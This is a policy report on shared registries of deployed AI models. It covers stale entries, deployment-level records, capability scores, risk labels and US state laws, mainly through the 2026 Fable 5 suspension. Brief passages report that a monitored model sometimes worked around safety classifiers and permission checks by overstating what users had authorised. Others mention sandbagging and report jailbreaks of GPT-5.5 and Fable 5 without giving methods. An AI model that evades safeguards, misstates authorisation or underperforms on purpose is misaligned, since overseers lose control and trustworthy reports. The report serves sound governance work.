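# Shared registries of deployed AI models: keeping capability and safety information current across operators

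## What a shared registry of deployed models is, and why its entries go out of date

A shared registry of deployed AI models records which models are running, who runs them, what they can do and what protects against their misuse. "Shared" means that several organisations hold copies and add to them, and none is in charge of the others. Medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials have official registers, and a few legal registers for AI exist as well. But as of October 2026, no shared registry seems to operate across the companies that run the most advanced models.

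The closest things to a shared registry are plans for industry bodies and a collection compiled by outsiders. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release, and TechCentral reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a standards body on their own by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. These plans focus on testing and standards, though a standards body could one day keep a registry. Free Systems' *Model Cards* lets readers compare models from several companies, but its compilers rely on the safety documents those companies publish, and the companies do not submit information to it.

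The term "frontier model" has no precise boundary. In *Deployment corrections*, a plan for what AI companies should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) borrow a definition of it as a highly capable general-purpose model that may well have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. They add that binding law would need a much more precise definition. Lawmakers have often used the amount of computation that went into training, which De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, regards as a way to screen models, not a definition of risk.

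An operator is an organisation that runs an AI model, for itself or for others, whether or not it trained the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough hardware can become an operator. A safeguard is a measure around the model that limits harm, such as monitoring, login restrictions, or a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. A deployment is a particular model version running with particular safeguards for a particular group of users, including users within the operator's own organisation. An entry is a registry record that describes one deployment and has one named author. Its safety status, which covers the state of the deployment's evaluations, risk classification and safeguards, and any suspension, goes out of date fastest.

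*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the fullest earlier proposal, instead called for each national government to keep a central database. Developers would register a model before deployment and recheck its entry twice a year. That is often enough for the number of parameters or the computation used in training, which don't change, but far too infrequent for tracking a suspension that begins and ends within three weeks.

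### Who would look things up

An operator would consult the registry before letting its own AI agents call another firm's model. GitHub, for example, offers models from several companies in its coding assistant Copilot. It needs to know whether a model is available and to whom, what happens to customers' data, and whether the supplier silently passes some requests to a different model. At present, firms gather this information by hand. When one supplier withdrew two models in June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check their model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for references to those models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

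A government would use a registry to trace an incident. Suppose the US Commerce Department learns of a way around one model's safeguards. Its officials would want to know everywhere the model runs, which may include the developer's own website, three or four cloud platforms and a related product with weaker safeguards. McKernon and colleagues similarly argued that a registry would let governments share information quickly across borders after an extreme event.

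An evaluator would use the registry to choose what to test. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, within six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that the launch version blocked the serious attacks it knew of. The institute could not properly test that final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. If a registry entry had tied each test result to an exact configuration, other evaluators could have seen that the final version lacked a proper test and tried to test it themselves.

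### Claude Fable 5, from June to September 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the first model in the company's powerful Mythos class to reach the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong classifiers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot and warned that Anthropic's classifiers required customer data to be retained.

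A registry copied that evening and never updated would have listed roughly these details: Fable 5 was open to everyone, with its launch classifiers and 30-day retention of customer data, and Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners.

It was accurate for three days. Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

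According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's export-control office confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, and a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It is doubtful that the law reaches this far. Someone who uses a hosted model sends text and gets text back but never receives the weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes treating this as the release of a technology as a considerable stretch. A registry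 would still have had to record the suspension.

The two sides also gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote of the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model find software flaws. It added that several weaker models could find the same flaws. A Commerce under secretary later told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported.

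On 26 June Lutnick let a list of named entities use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 remained unavailable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN, 2026), and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Some accounts give 18 days, counting from the start of the controls on 12 June to their end on 30 June, while others give 19 because access did not return until 1 July. Customers of the big cloud platforms waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

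| Date (2026) | The facts | The copy of 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 open to the public; Mythos 5 open to a few partners | Correct |
| 12 June, evening | Both models off for all customers | Wrong about access to both |
| 26 June | Fable 5 off; listed entities may use Mythos 5 | Wrong about Fable 5, and about who may use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | No licence needed; Fable 5 still off | Wrong about access to Fable 5 |
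| 1 July | Fable 5 back on Anthropic's platforms, with a new classifier | Correct about access there, wrong about the clouds and the safeguards |
| 1 September | Successor Fable 5.1 out; new data terms for some customers | Wrong about safeguards, and for those customers about data |

The change in the 1 July row is the easiest to miss. Anyone who checked the old copy against the website would have found the model available, as recorded, and might have stopped there. But Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The data terms went out of date next. On 1 September, GitHub (2026) told customers that approved enterprises could use Fable 5 and its successor without data retention, and that the terms would change again later.

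Some information stayed true throughout but was of little help. AWS's catalogue entry, *Claude Fable 5*, lists a launch date of 9 June 2026 and an end of life no sooner than 9 June 2027. Both dates would have been correct on 20 June, when no customer could use the model.

There was also no end date to record, because "until further notice" does not give one. Even the return was conditional. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

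### The conditions such a registry works under

Updating the copy is harder than it sounds when the organisations involved are on several continents, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Messages arrive late or get lost, and a person still waiting for one can't tell which has happened. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), a fault at an upstream provider caused errors from Fable 5 for Copilot users from 17:33 to 22:04 UTC on 16 July 2026. The first public notice came at 21:05, three and a half hours after the errors began. Pingoru, a service that tracks other firms' status pages, therefore lists the incident as 59 minutes long in its own *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), although it lasted about four and a half hours.

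Timestamps can put notices in the wrong order because clocks disagree. The directive reached Anthropic on 12 June in Washington, when it was already 13 June in Tokyo. Software can easily convert time zones, but computers' own clocks also run fast or slow, which is harder to handle. Suppose the clock on one of an operator's servers is ten minutes fast. At 5:15 that server sends a routine notice that a model is available, stamped 5:25. At 5:22 another server, whose clock is right, sends a notice that the model is suspended. A receiver that keeps the notice with the later stamp will wrongly list the model as available.

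Links fail for hours or days, for example when a cable is cut or an operator disconnects its own systems after a break-in. Engineers use the term "partition" for a period when some participants cannot reach others. An operator out of contact from 11 to 14 June would in good faith have kept listing Fable 5 as available.

Some fields in an entry would stay empty even if every message got through, because the participants are rivals and governments also withhold information. Amazon sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud, builds its own models, and employs the researchers whose report preceded the ban. According to TechCentral, xAI is the only major frontier company outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group. Nobody has explained how a US-based body would bring in Chinese developers. De Mooy writes that the White House is keeping its framework for reviewing frontier models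 secret, and the specific commitments that Anthropic made in June remain undisclosed.

### Three ways an entry goes wrong

An entry may be wrong from the start. TheNote's *Claude Fable 5 Global Access Restored* (2026), a guide for businesses, dates the end of the controls to 4 July and the model's return to 5 July, and so counts an outage of 23 days. CNN had reported the end of the controls on 30 June. Anyone can check this mistake. OpenAI's report on the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 is harder to check. It may be entirely accurate, but outsiders had no way to verify it.

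An entry may also be accurate at first, until the facts change. O'Brien and colleagues list what an operator can do to a model already in use: block certain users, limit how often anyone may call it, remove features, forbid some purposes, or shut it down. Each of these can make an entry outdated while the model keeps its name. A model's capabilities can also change without any action by the operator, when outsiders find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

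An author may also issue a correction that doesn't reach readers who have the earlier version. On 12 June, GitHub added a note about the suspension to the top of its launch announcement and left the original text below, including the sentence that Fable 5 "is now available". A customer who had saved the page on 9 June would have that sentence but not the note.

An entry can be wrong because it was false when written, because the facts have since changed, or because a correction was lost. These cases look the same from outside, but they need different fixes. Only someone who can check the entry independently can catch a false statement. When the facts change, the author has to update the entry. To guard against lost corrections, the author can send them repeatedly, or entries can be set to expire automatically.

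Two tools from cryptography help with part of this. A digital signature is a code that an author computes from a message with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed the message and nobody has altered it since. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Two operators can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold the same version of an entry, without sending each other the whole text.

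Neither tool shows whether the text was true when written or is still true. If Anthropic had signed its entry for Fable 5 on 9 June, the signature would still have passed every check on 20 June, eight days after the company switched the model off.

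## What one entry describes: the deployment, its capabilities and its safeguards

The entry that Anthropic might have signed on 9 June could have described any of four things: a file of weights, a dated version of a model, a model together with its tools and safeguards, or the company itself. This choice determines when somebody must correct the entry. If entries describe weights, an operator can remove every safeguard without making its entry inaccurate.

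A file of weights is the simplest unit to register, because its hash identifies it exactly, but the same weights can be deployed with different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The accompanying safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 blocks a range of biology and cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only customers vetted by Anthropic can call it directly. At launch these were certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A registry of weights would hold a single entry for both, with no place to record the difference in safeguards.

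Dated versions do a little better, since the two configurations have different names. They fail when the safeguards change under the same name, as on 1 July, when Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. They also don't cover products built on a model. Claude Security, for example, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer, vetted or not. It scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Even vetted customers may face different restrictions under the same model name, because Anthropic relaxes the life-science safeguards through one verification programme and planned to relax the cyber safeguards through another.

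If the unit is the deployment, Fable 5.1 for the public, Mythos 5.1 for approved life scientists and Claude Security for enterprises each get their own entry. This means more entries, some of them awkward to write. For example, a deployment can contain two models. At its launch in June, Fable 5 automatically passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An entry for Fable 5 would have had to name both models.

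### Cases that strain the definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but planned to open its full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That makes at least two deployments of one model. Someone who read only the public entry would underestimate the risk, because an attacker who breaks the public safeguards gets closer to the capabilities the testers have. Entries for the same weights should therefore share a version hash, so that a reader who finds one can find the rest.

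A model that several clouds offer needs several entries. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to the big clouds later, so until then a single entry would have been wrong about one or the other. A company that passes on another company's model may know little about it. GitHub can tell Copilot users whether Fable 5 is available and on what data terms, but it probably learns of a retrained classifier only if Anthropic mentions it. Its entry could cover what GitHub controls and refer to Anthropic's entry for the rest. The operator field also needs a legal name, because "Anthropic" alone could mean more than one company. In the European Economic Area, the provider of Anthropic's models is Anthropic Ireland, Limited.

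Models that never leave their developer are easy to overlook. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before public deployment, so a model used only by staff would have no entry. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) distinguishes research in sealed-off computer environments, internal deployment (when employees use a model for practical work), and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.

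Internal use is worth recording. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own, but an outside operator might still want to know about them. An entry could begin on the day employees start to use a model for practical work. That would leave out models still in research. OpenAI concluded from its July incident with the model-hosting site Hugging Face that sealed environments alone can't contain highly capable models, which is a reason to start entries earlier, at least for the most capable ones.

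Open-weight models are the hardest case because once a developer has published a model, it doesn't know who runs it. McKernon and colleagues propose recording whether a model is open-source, which is useful but doesn't describe any particular deployment. Each organisation that runs the model could issue its own entry listing any safeguards it has. Many will not, so the entries will cover only some of the model's deployments, possibly a small share.

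It is also hard to say when two copies count as the same model. Copies with matching hashes do, but a different hash shows very little, because a copy gets a new hash whether someone has retrained it to stop refusing dangerous requests or only rounded its numbers to fit on cheaper hardware. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a design for a registry of AI agents, describes a similar problem. The same agent may appear in several repositories with no sign of which copy is authoritative, and agents that claim the same capabilities may behave differently because of a changed model, a different context or even different hardware. *AgentHub* proposes combining permanent identifiers, statements in which registries vouch for each other's records, and tests that anyone can rerun.

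For open weights, a "derived from" field with the hash of the original would help, but it relies on modifiers to fill it in honestly. If someone leaves it blank, the new hash won't show that the model was derived from another.

### Registering firms instead

Some of these difficulties disappear if the registry describes companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. They take as their example SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually takes in models that are nowhere near the frontier. (A later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million to deal with this.)

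Ball and Ramakrishnan have two further objections to using the model as the unit of regulation. A system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, and neither counts towards a training threshold. Some dangers also don't come from any particular model, such as an insider sabotaging a safety-critical system or careless handling of secret algorithms. They would instead cover any firm whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. They estimate that five to ten firms are at the US frontier, and point out that American law already regulates firms in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

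The argument about surrounding software is correct, but it is a reason to register deployments rather than weights. A firm-level record doesn't show which models are running. On 20 June, Anthropic's company record could have listed the same spending, policies and staff as on 9 June, even though both of its newest models were off. An operator whose agents were about to call Fable 5 would not have learned from that record that the model was off. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that runs a powerful open model without safeguards.

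The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whom a law should bind, while a registry's designers have to decide what a record describes. Ball and Ramakrishnan also keep a place for model-level rules within a system built around firms. A spending threshold could determine which companies have to report, and those companies could then report on their deployments. Facts about the whole firm, such as how it protects its weights from theft, could go into one record per operator, and the operator's deployment entries could refer to that record.

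### A capability result is a dated claim

An entry for GPT-6 Astra might include its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, published when the model launched, reports scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of non-public games.

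The main difference is the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, sends back its moves and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow. The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. At "max", the model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness.

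The harness affected Astra's scores far more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the lowest came at "low" effort rather than "none".

ARC Prize defends both numbers. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. A registry can hold both numbers as long as it records which harness produced each. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still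 far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

Sol's low score was misleading. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also suggest that the harness lowered scores.

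A score is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a measurement of what a model can do. Solving a problem shows that the model is able to, at least with the help it was given. If it fails, the cause may be the harness, the prompt, a missing tool or a refusal. Anthropic found that refusals lowered its model's results on some biological-weapons tests, so it reports several scores for those tests from an earlier snapshot trained without the usual refusals. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging or else for a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

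High scores can also mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grading may pass designs that wouldn't work in a living cell and fail some that might.

The version of the test also matters. Anthropic recently updated its copy of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old copy, but on the new one Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't think the differences mean much, and it's probably right, but a registry that listed an old score beside a new one would produce a ranking with no real basis.

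A capability field should record the date of the test, who ran it, the model version, the harness and tools used, and the score. It can include "failed X in this setup in August" or "not tested", but not "can't do X".

### High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

Most readers will look for the summary label rather than work through a list of scores. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such labels, each with two levels for biological and chemical weapons.

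| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Upper level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can be connected to equipment and make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons |

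At the lower levels, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's definition looks nearly the same but names no year. As better tools spread, a company could find that its model adds little compared with current tools, but would still find that it adds a lot compared with those of 2021.

The upper levels differ more. A model that could run a laboratory and produce a known, regulated virus without help, but never had an original idea, would be Critical by OpenAI's definition. It would not reach CB-2, which is about new weapons. Anthropic cites weak original thinking as one reason for placing Mythos 5.1 below that level.

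The companies also reach their labels in different ways. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats its recent models as if they did. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber abilities had reached Critical. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it believed that the model met the threshold. A database entry that gives only "Critical" could mean that the company believes the model meets the threshold, that it cannot rule this out, or that it is treating the model this way as a precaution, as Anthropic does.

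Astra's rating has no counterpart in CB-1 or CB-2, because they cover only chemical and biological weapons. The rating also depends on more than the model's weights. One of the two ways to meet OpenAI's cyber definition refers to a "tool-augmented model", and the company describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", both of which the public may lack.

The companies' thresholds for AI research also differ. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, among other possible signs, it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI. A model that led to a sustained tripling of the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

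A reader also cannot work out the safeguards from the label. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 but still applied extra restrictions on advanced biology, because the model was capable enough to concern the company. Labels also change meaning over time. OpenAI's published definitions date from April 2025, and by August 2026 the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

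A common scale would solve this, and OpenAI has suggested one. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow "comparable standards". It proposes basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The published values also come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

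For now, a registry should copy each label as its issuer wrote it, along with the framework's name and version, the date, and whether the issuer thinks the model passed the threshold or only can't rule that out. Translating "CB-1" into "High" would add a claim that neither company has made.

### Two dates

An operator's server can repeat an announcement every hour without anyone at the company looking at it. Each repeat is useful because it shows that the server is working and that the author has not withdrawn the entry, but it doesn't show whether anyone has checked the contents recently. An entry therefore needs one date for when its author last announced it and another for when somebody last checked the evidence behind it. An automatic refresh updates the announcement date but must not change the evidence date.

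Astra shows how much older a judgement can be than its latest announcement. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. If a server had announced that conclusion every hour until the new judgement of 1 September, readers would have received about 600 announcements, all based on the evidence of 6 August. A reader who saw only the announcement date at the end of the month would have taken a three-week-old judgement for one made within the hour.

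A document's publication date can't serve as the evidence date either. Anthropic published its latest company-wide risk report in August 2026, but the report covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July, so the information was already more than two weeks old when it came out.

The standard for checking an entry has to be fairly strict. In the twice-yearly recheck that McKernon and colleagues propose, a busy employee could confirm an entry just by clicking a button. The evidence date should change only when someone reruns a test or compares the claim with the deployment as it currently runs, and the entry's author should record which of these happened. The date should change even if the result is the same, because a recently confirmed finding is stronger evidence than one nobody has checked for months.

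An entry has to give the exact version that each result came from, because a recent date isn't enough if the deployment has changed since. If the operator replaces a classifier on Tuesday, a robustness test from Monday is weak evidence about the new one.

### A worked entry

An entry for the public version of Fable 5.1 might look like this. Anthropic has not issued one. The identifier, hashes, suspension state, announcement times and sequence number are illustrative, and the other details follow the model's system card.

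| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | anthropic / fable-5.1 / own-platforms / public |
| Version hash | Weights: 9f2c…e41a (the same in every Mythos 5.1 entry). Safeguard settings: b7d0…33c8 |
| Operator | Anthropic |
| Access group | General public |
| Capability results | Virology Capabilities Test: 0.58. Method: updated version of the test, run on Mythos 5.1 or an earlier snapshot of it. Date: by 1 September 2026 |
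| Risk classification | Treated as CB-1; judged below CB-2. Framework: Responsible Scaling Policy. Date: by 1 September 2026 |
| Safeguards | Classifiers block high-risk biology and cyber requests; users may search source code for vulnerabilities |
| Suspension state | Not suspended |
| Evidence last checked | 1 September 2026 |
| Last announced | 7 October 2026, 12:00 UTC |
| Author | Anthropic, with digital signature |
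| Sequence number | 37 |
| Expiry | 8 October 2026, 12:00 UTC |

The author raises the sequence number by one with each announcement, here once a day since the launch. A receiver with two copies keeps the one with the higher number, without having to trust anyone's clock. The receiver should stop relying on the copy at its expiry time unless a new announcement arrives.

The 0.58 in the capability row is the score of the model without Fable 5.1's extra safeguards, so it indicates what the weights can do, not how much help a member of the public would get. An analyst needs this score to judge how bad a successful jailbreak would be, but needs tests of Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on to judge the risk in everyday use. If the entry omitted the test method, it would suggest that anyone with an account can use the full capability measured by the score.

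The date in that row is also vaguer than it should be. "By 1 September" refers to the day the system card came out, which is only the latest possible date for the test. A registry with a field for the day of the test would give a more precise date.

Most of these fields have a counterpart in AgentHub, where the entries describe agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. Pautsch and colleagues keep an agent's manifest, a structured description of its capabilities, permissions and connections, fixed after publication. The registry files the manifest under its own hash, so anyone who downloads it can recompute the hash and check that they have the right text. Changing the description requires a new version. The registry keeps information that can change, such as search indexes, summaries of evidence and the agent's current state, outside the manifest.

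AgentHub keeps test results in separate records. Each record is tied to one version and one manifest hash, and contains the method, the inputs and settings, and the outputs. The manifest includes a policy on what evidence to expect and how to judge its freshness. The agent's state comes from an append-only log. A version can be active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and the log gives a time and a reason for each change. When a program requests an agent, the registry must not return a retired or revoked version.

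In the Fable 5.1 entry, this split would fix the weights, the safeguard settings and each finished test result, but let the access group, suspension state, sequence number and expiry change. Retraining a classifier would produce a new hash for the safeguard settings, so readers could see that the earlier robustness tests applied to the old settings. Readers of the UK institute's GPT-5.5 results did not have this information.

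Some parts of AgentHub's design don't carry over to deployed models. Anyone can recompute the hash of a published manifest, but nobody outside Anthropic can recompute the hash of weights that never leave its servers, so the weights hash in the entry is just another statement by the author. It still shows which entries are listed as using the same model. AgentHub also has no state for a paused deployment. In June, Fable 5 was switched off with no end date, but it was neither retired nor permanently revoked. A registry of deployments needs a "suspended" state that records who ordered the suspension, when it began and what would end it.

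AgentHub is also still mostly a plan. Pautsch and colleagues had built a prototype, but their first experiment tested only search, with eight agents and 24 queries. They had not yet measured how quickly a revocation reaches every copy of the registry, or how often an outdated copy leads someone to use an agent that is no longer safe.

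## The registers and reports that exist today, and how current they are

Proposals to register AI models by law are older than AgentHub, which software engineers designed, and were mainly meant to let governments see who was building what. In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) suggested starting registration slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers would confidentially tell a secure government office how large a model was, how and on what data they had trained it, and what they knew it could do. The weights and the data would stay with the company.

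Governments would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so a customer could ask its supplier for proof of registration. A company that gave the registry inadequate or deceptive information would, at a minimum, lose its registration.

McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield again among the authors, worked out the idea in more detail a year later. Their registry would record:

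- who developed the model, and whether its weights are open
- its size in parameters, its architecture in outline, and the computation and hardware behind it
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- how the company secures the model's key components
- the methods and results of the developer's tests
- what the model does, and how the company monitors it after release

Most of this describes how the developer built the model. The last item touches on safeguards, but the list has no field for a suspension. To save developers work, McKernon and colleagues would also let them group models into families and update the information only for the most capable ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which answered the requests that Fable 5 passed on in June, might then have had no current entry.

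They propose fines set as a percentage of yearly turnover, but would rely first on the rule that third parties may use only registered models. This rule is clever because a regulator doesn't have to find every unregistered model if customers refuse to buy them. However, customers check only whether a model is on the register, not whether its entry is right. Fable 5 would have passed that check on 20 June, when it was switched off.

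The rule also makes it urgent to tell customers about removals. Once a government removes a model from the registry, any customer that keeps using it is breaking the law, even if it doesn't know about the removal. The Carnegie commentary includes removal as a penalty but has no procedure for notifying customers.

### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

No American state has adopted the rule about third parties. Three have passed laws on frontier AI, but by December 2026 only California's SB 53 was in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

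The state laws are deliberately similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and later amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July and became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

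The New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The laws mostly exclude companies that only run models trained by others, and so exclude many operators as this report uses the term.

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, lists what the report must contain. Every developer must give the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators took part.

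Whether a developer owes a new report depends largely on what counts as a substantial modification, and large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide this. Anthropic, for example, added a classifier to Fable 5 before the model's return on 1 July. The law refers to a modified version of the model, and a classifier is a separate system, so a developer could argue that adding one requires no new report.

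The suspension on 12 June is a clearer case. General restrictions on use belong in the report, and a licence requirement for every foreign national is surely such a restriction. But the report is due when the model is deployed, and the section doesn't require the developer to revise it afterwards. The developer also doesn't have to report that it has withdrawn a model. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording.

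The ban on false statements probably doesn't fill this gap. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A description of Fable 5 written on 9 June was accurate that day. A statement about whether customers can use a model also probably isn't about catastrophic risk.

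### New York's portal

New York comes closest to keeping a register. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), on 10 November 2026 the state opened a portal where large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register before the law takes effect. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme.

However, the statement that developers must file under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* describes the company, not its models. It contains the company's names, addresses, principal owners and three contact people. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the list won't show which models are running. This is close to the firm-level approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

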